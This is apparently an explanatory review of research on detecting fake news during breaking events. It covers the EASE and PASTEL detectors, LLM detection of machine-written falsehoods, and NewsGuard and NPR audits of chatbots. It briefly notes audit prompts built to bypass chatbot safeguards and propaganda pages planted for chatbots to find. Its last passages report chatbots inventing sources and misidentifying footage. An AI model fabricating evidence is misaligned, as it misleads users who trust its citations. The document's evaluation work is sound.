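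Treating missing evidence as a sign of falsehood works better on this dataset than it would in an emergency. Other outlets usually cover a story that the BBC has reported, but they don't cover a false one, such as the dismissal of a Prime Minister Dupont. In the first hour after a dam bursts, other outlets may not have covered the true reports either.

Wei and colleagues tried to imitate the shortage of evidence about new events by hiding each item's original source from the search. When people checked 100 items from each dataset, they found no reliable evidence for 37 of the recent items, compared with 21 from Weibo and 15 from GossipCop. But the paper describes no date limit on search results, and the oldest items were more than a year old when the paper was published, so the test is more like checking old news than breaking news.

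The paper also does not state which articles each detector was trained on for this test, although it presents the dataset as a test of generalisation. The near-random scores of the text-and-picture detectors suggest that they were trained on older collections. *EASE* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025), the code released with the paper, takes separate training, validation and test files for each dataset, but the recent news comes as a single file.

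This uncertainty matters most for EASE, because its lead over DEFAME depends on fine-tuning the components that judge its evidence and reasoning. Without that fine-tuning, EASE's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below DEFAME's. If the fine-tuning used items from RealTimeNews-25, EASE had an advantage over the other systems.

### Falling back from evidence to tone

EASE handles each item in up to three stages. A language model first searches the web, reads the top three pages for each query, summarises them and searches again if it has found too little. A smaller language model, the evaluator, then checks whether the evidence is consistent, sufficiently detailed and from credible sources. If the evidence passes, a BERT-based classifier called the evidence expert classifies the item using its text, the evidence and the evaluator's reasons.

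If the evidence is insufficient, EASE discards it and uses reasoning instead. A language model checks whether the story fits common knowledge, whether its causes and effects follow a logical pattern, whether it is physically possible and whether its figures are realistic. Another evaluator checks whether this analysis is reliable enough for a reasoning expert to use. If it isn't, a language model looks for inflammatory, exaggerated or biased wording, and a sentiment expert then gives the verdict.

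Wei and colleagues illustrate the fallbacks with posts from October 2025. One described a march in "the capital of Venezuela, Alaskan". The search found too little to check the march, but the reasoning stage caught the error because the capital is Caracas. That fact long predates the march, so catching the error took background knowledge and almost no logic.

Another post described a "terrifying" power cut in Barcelona. The search found a large outage from April but nothing recent, and the reasoning was inconclusive because such an outage was possible. The sentiment expert correctly called the post fake, partly because of the phrases "total silence" and "I was in bed", which a resident describing a real power cut might also use. EASE wrongly labelled as real a calmly worded claim that climate change does not make hurricanes more dangerous. The evidence and reasoning seemed contradictory,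 and the tone seemed neutral.

The researchers also tested each expert alone and in pairs, which gives the most direct comparison of the signals.

| Experts used | Macro F1, GossipCop | Macro F1, RealTimeNews-25 | Accuracy, RealTimeNews-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.787 | 0.591 | 60.7% |
| Reasoning | 0.782 | 0.554 | 57.6% |
| Sentiment | 0.774 | 0.515 | 53.5% |
| Evidence and reasoning | 0.813 | 0.652 | 65.9% |
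| Evidence and sentiment | 0.795 | 0.650 | 65.7% |
| Reasoning and sentiment | 0.767 | 0.585 | 60.1% |
| All three | 0.836 | 0.754 | 75.6% |

On the old celebrity news, the three signals were almost equally useful alone. On the recent news, evidence did best and sentiment worst, as one would expect if facts transfer better than style. However, all three lost most of their value. Evidence alone beat the majority baseline by only four points and reasoning by one, while sentiment fell below it. By the same calculation as before, the sentiment expert flagged 38% of false items and 34% of true ones.

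Adding sentiment to evidence and reasoning raised accuracy by 9.7 points, nearly as much as adding reasoning to evidence and sentiment (9.9 points). This is surprising because the sentiment expert decides only the items that the other experts leave undecided. If these were 30% of the total, it would have to be about 32 points more accurate on them than whichever expert replaced it in the two-expert version.

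Tone may be more informative when nothing else is available, or the sentiment expert may have learned that the remaining items are mostly fake, since invented events have no coverage to find. Comparing the expert with a fallback that always answers "fake" would separate these explanations, but the paper includes no such test. In the paper's prompt, the language model also has to judge from the tone whether the news is true, so some of its background knowledge may affect the verdict.

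Using style as a last resort still makes sense in principle, because tone is quick to check. EASE took 83 to 110 seconds per item, nearly all of it spent searching, while the sentiment analysis took seven seconds. But relying on style at this stage is risky, because nobody can yet correct a mistake on the items that remain.

### Nineteen signs of credibility

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) compared a longer list of signals in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*. In their method, PASTEL, the language model Llama2-70B answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 19 questions about an article, such as whether it cites experts, has a sensational title or contains insults. A "yes" always counts against the article.

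A second program combines the answers without using any true or false labels. It estimates how much weight to give each question from the pattern of answers across many articles. It also adjusts for overlap between questions, because if articles that cite no documents usually cite no experts either, counting these as two independent warnings would exaggerate their importance.

The researchers trained PASTEL and RoBERTa on one dataset and tested them on another, using PolitiFact, GossipCop and the crowdworker and celebrity datasets described earlier. RoBERTa was trained on labelled articles, while PASTEL used unlabelled articles only to learn how to weight its questions. The table shows averages of the published macro F1 scores. The crowdworker dataset is counted as political, as it was by the researchers, although that dataset also covers subjects such as sport and technology.

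| | RoBERTa | PASTEL |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Another dataset on the same topic | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| A dataset on a different topic | 0.41 | 0.75 |

RoBERTa was better on familiar data but did worse than chance on new topics, while PASTEL did almost as well on new topics as on familiar data. Leite and colleagues report averages across datasets of 0.75 for PASTEL and 0.46 for RoBERTa, a relative gain of 63%, though their table of individual results gives 0.74 and 0.47, a gain of 57%. PASTEL also did much better than asking Llama2 directly whether an article contained misinformation, which scored 0.57. The questions therefore helped, and PASTEL's results did not come only from the model's memory of verdicts on old stories, though memory may have contributed.

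RoBERTa's score fell much less when it was trained on one celebrity collection and tested on the other. It scored 0.74 in one direction, where PASTEL scored 0.81, and both scored 0.69 in the other. Patterns learned from labelled text can transfer when the subject and the kind of falsehood stay similar, as Wang's thesis also found for these datasets.

Leite and colleagues then tested whether each signal was associated with falsehood in each dataset. The table sorts the 19 signals by the kind of information they use. A few could fit in more than one group. Bias, for example, can show in an article's wording as well as in its choice of facts.

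| Kind of signal | Associated with falsehood in all four datasets | Associated only in some |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Sensationalism, emotional tone, clickbait title, poor spelling, stereotypes | Capitals and repeated punctuation, polarising language, insults, personal opinion, calls to action |
| Reasoning | Title that doesn't match the article | Claims about correlation or causation, bias |
| Support for claims | No evidence, no documents cited, no experts cited, unverified claims, unreliable sources, no other outlet reporting the story | – |

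All six signals about support held up, compared with five of the ten stylistic signals and one of the three about reasoning. Four of the six signals with the strongest associations concerned support, and the other two were sensationalism and a mismatched title. Capitals and repeated punctuation, which stand out in the post about the burst dam, were associated with falsehood in entertainment but not consistently in politics.

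These results support the use of evidence less than they seem to. PASTEL reads only the article and doesn't search for outside evidence. Its question about documents is whether the article cites any, not whether they exist or agree with it, so an invented study could count. Llama2's answers about whether other outlets had reported a story were also guesses. The signals about support mostly describe how professional journalists write, so, like many stylistic signals, they may partly identify the outlet.

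The table does not show that causal reasoning fails to transfer, either. Its causal signal records only whether an article makes a causal claim, and a sound claim counts against the article as much as an absurd one. A weak signal could also reach statistical significance only in GossipCop, because GossipCop supplied more than 17,000 articles and the other three datasets fewer than 700 each.

Removing one question at a time had little effect. Leaving out the question about cited documents lowered F1 by 1.1% on average, and leaving out the one about sensationalism lowered it by 0.9%. Leaving out the general question about supporting evidence raised F1 by 0.4%, probably because other questions overlapped with it. Leite and colleagues did not try removing all the stylistic questions together, or all the questions about support, so it remains unknown which kind accounts for PASTEL's success.

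PASTEL missed 33% of false articles and wrongly flagged 11% of real ones. The false articles it caught triggered an average of 7.6 of the 19 signals, while those it missed triggered 0.9. PASTEL will usually miss a false article that is sober, consistent and full of references, whatever the topic. The tests measured transfer between collections from 2018 or earlier, not to a new event, although the method could be applied to one as soon as articles about it appear.

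### What stronger models notice

Llama2 is an old model, and stronger ones are much better at finding false details in a text. The table shows the share of machine-written false stories that different models identified. The stories come from a collection by Wang and colleagues, and a model had revised each one repeatedly. "Minor distortions" are stories that begin with a true fact and change a detail.

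| Model | Expanded false statements | Minor distortions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, without reasoning | 87% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 88% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, more reasoning | 95% | 66% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. Reasoning helped Gemini 3 Flash with every type of story but had mixed effects on GPT-5.1. Because every story is false, part of the difference between models could arise because one is more likely to answer "fake" regardless of the story.

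The researchers also had another model sort the main reasons for Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts by whether they concerned facts, names, sources, timing, style, structure or context. When Gemini was right, its reasons were mostly factual inconsistencies and wrong names. When it was wrong, context and factual claims appeared more often. This suggests that strong models rely more on content than on tone, though a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer.

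Some changes made the stories harder to detect. Gemini 3 Flash detected stories that cited made-up authorities more often than stories with extra true facts or a more journalistic style. A made-up authority adds another possible error, while extra true facts make a false story more plausible. None of these tests gave the models evidence from the time of an event.

### Before and after the reports arrive

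Xu and colleagues measured how verdicts change as evidence appears. They gave 18 language models the same 4,392 claims about news from November 2025, with the evidence available three days before the headline date, on that date, and three days after. The models could answer "real", "fake" or "ambiguous", and "ambiguous" was correct when there was not yet enough evidence to settle the claim. The table gives the models' accuracy.

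| Model | Three days before | Headline date | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% |

Before the event, a program that always abstained would have been more accurate than any of the 18 models. That program would be useless later, and even at the early date its macro F1 would be only about 30, compared with 64 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 therefore identified some of the claims that the early evidence could settle, and usually abstained on the rest.

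Llama-3.3-70B kept giving definite verdicts when it had almost no evidence. Xu and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as aware of uncertainty because it did well when "ambiguous" was usually the correct answer. But its accuracy was 50% once evidence had arrived, which suggests that it may just have been inclined to abstain. A system for new events needs to abstain when evidence is lacking and give correct verdicts once it arrives, and a test at a single date can't show whether it does both.

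Most models' scores changed a lot between the early evidence and the evidence available by the headline date. Three more days of evidence added at most a few points, though evidence on a local rumour would probably arrive more slowly.

### Chatbots during breaking news

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, regularly tests how public chatbots respond to falsehoods in the news. According to Euronews (2025), analysts write three prompts for each of ten false claims. One is neutral, one is worded as if the claim were true, and one is designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbot can correct the claim, repeat it or decline to answer.

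According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about current events but exposed them to unreliable pages, including some that propagandists had created for chatbots to find.

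The headline figure doesn't show that corrections must also have risen, from 51% of responses to 65%, because the chatbots now answered questions they had previously refused. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 26% to 35%. Whether the overall change is better or worse depends on how much more harm a false answer does than no answer, and that difference could be large during a flood or an attack.

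The June 2025 audit is the closest thing to a breaking-news test, because war broke out between Israel and Iran that month and two state lawmakers were shot in Minnesota. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes the chatbots' high error rate to this surge of events. The table compares June with July, using NewsGuard's figures for June and those in its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

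| 11 chatbots | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The chatbots made more errors and abstained more often in June, as one would expect if reliable reports were scarce. But each audit used only ten claims, so a single claim that fooled every chatbot could move the error rate by ten points. The rate was back up to 35% in August. The choice of claims may therefore explain as much of the variation as the pace of events. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an error rate of more than 28% in January 2026, when NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on another ten claims.

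A later test was more encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025. In July 2026 the researchers asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots corrected the falsehood about three quarters of the time. Compared with ordinary search results, they left falsehoods unchallenged less often, and the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

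These figures do not show how much chatbots had improved since the 2025 audits, because NPR left out prompts designed to bypass safeguards. Some of the stories were also months old, which gave fact-checkers time to publish corrections that the chatbots could find. The test contained no true stories, so a chatbot that disputed every story would have done very well.

In one of the more recent stories, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine for Russia's June 2026 shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it. When asked about a Taiwanese petition, ChatGPT responded that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. Glockner and colleagues found that fact-checkers often examine a claim's source in the same way.

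Meta AI handled a different story less well. It attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video imitating the magazine. The warning that no official confirmation had turned up appeared only in the sixth paragraph of the answer. NPR counted such answers as failures because a reader could easily stop before reaching the warning.

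The main difficulty is still the supply of reliable reports. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. In the NPR test, Claude also cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded.

Chatbots can also invent evidence about pictures and videos. The British fact-checker Full Fact asked several chatbots about footage shared online when Iranian missiles struck Israel. Grok identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as a missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said the same video matched footage from an Israeli news outlet and supplied a street name and a date in October 2024. An answer like this looks like a well-sourced correction, so a detector that rewards citations would rate it highly.
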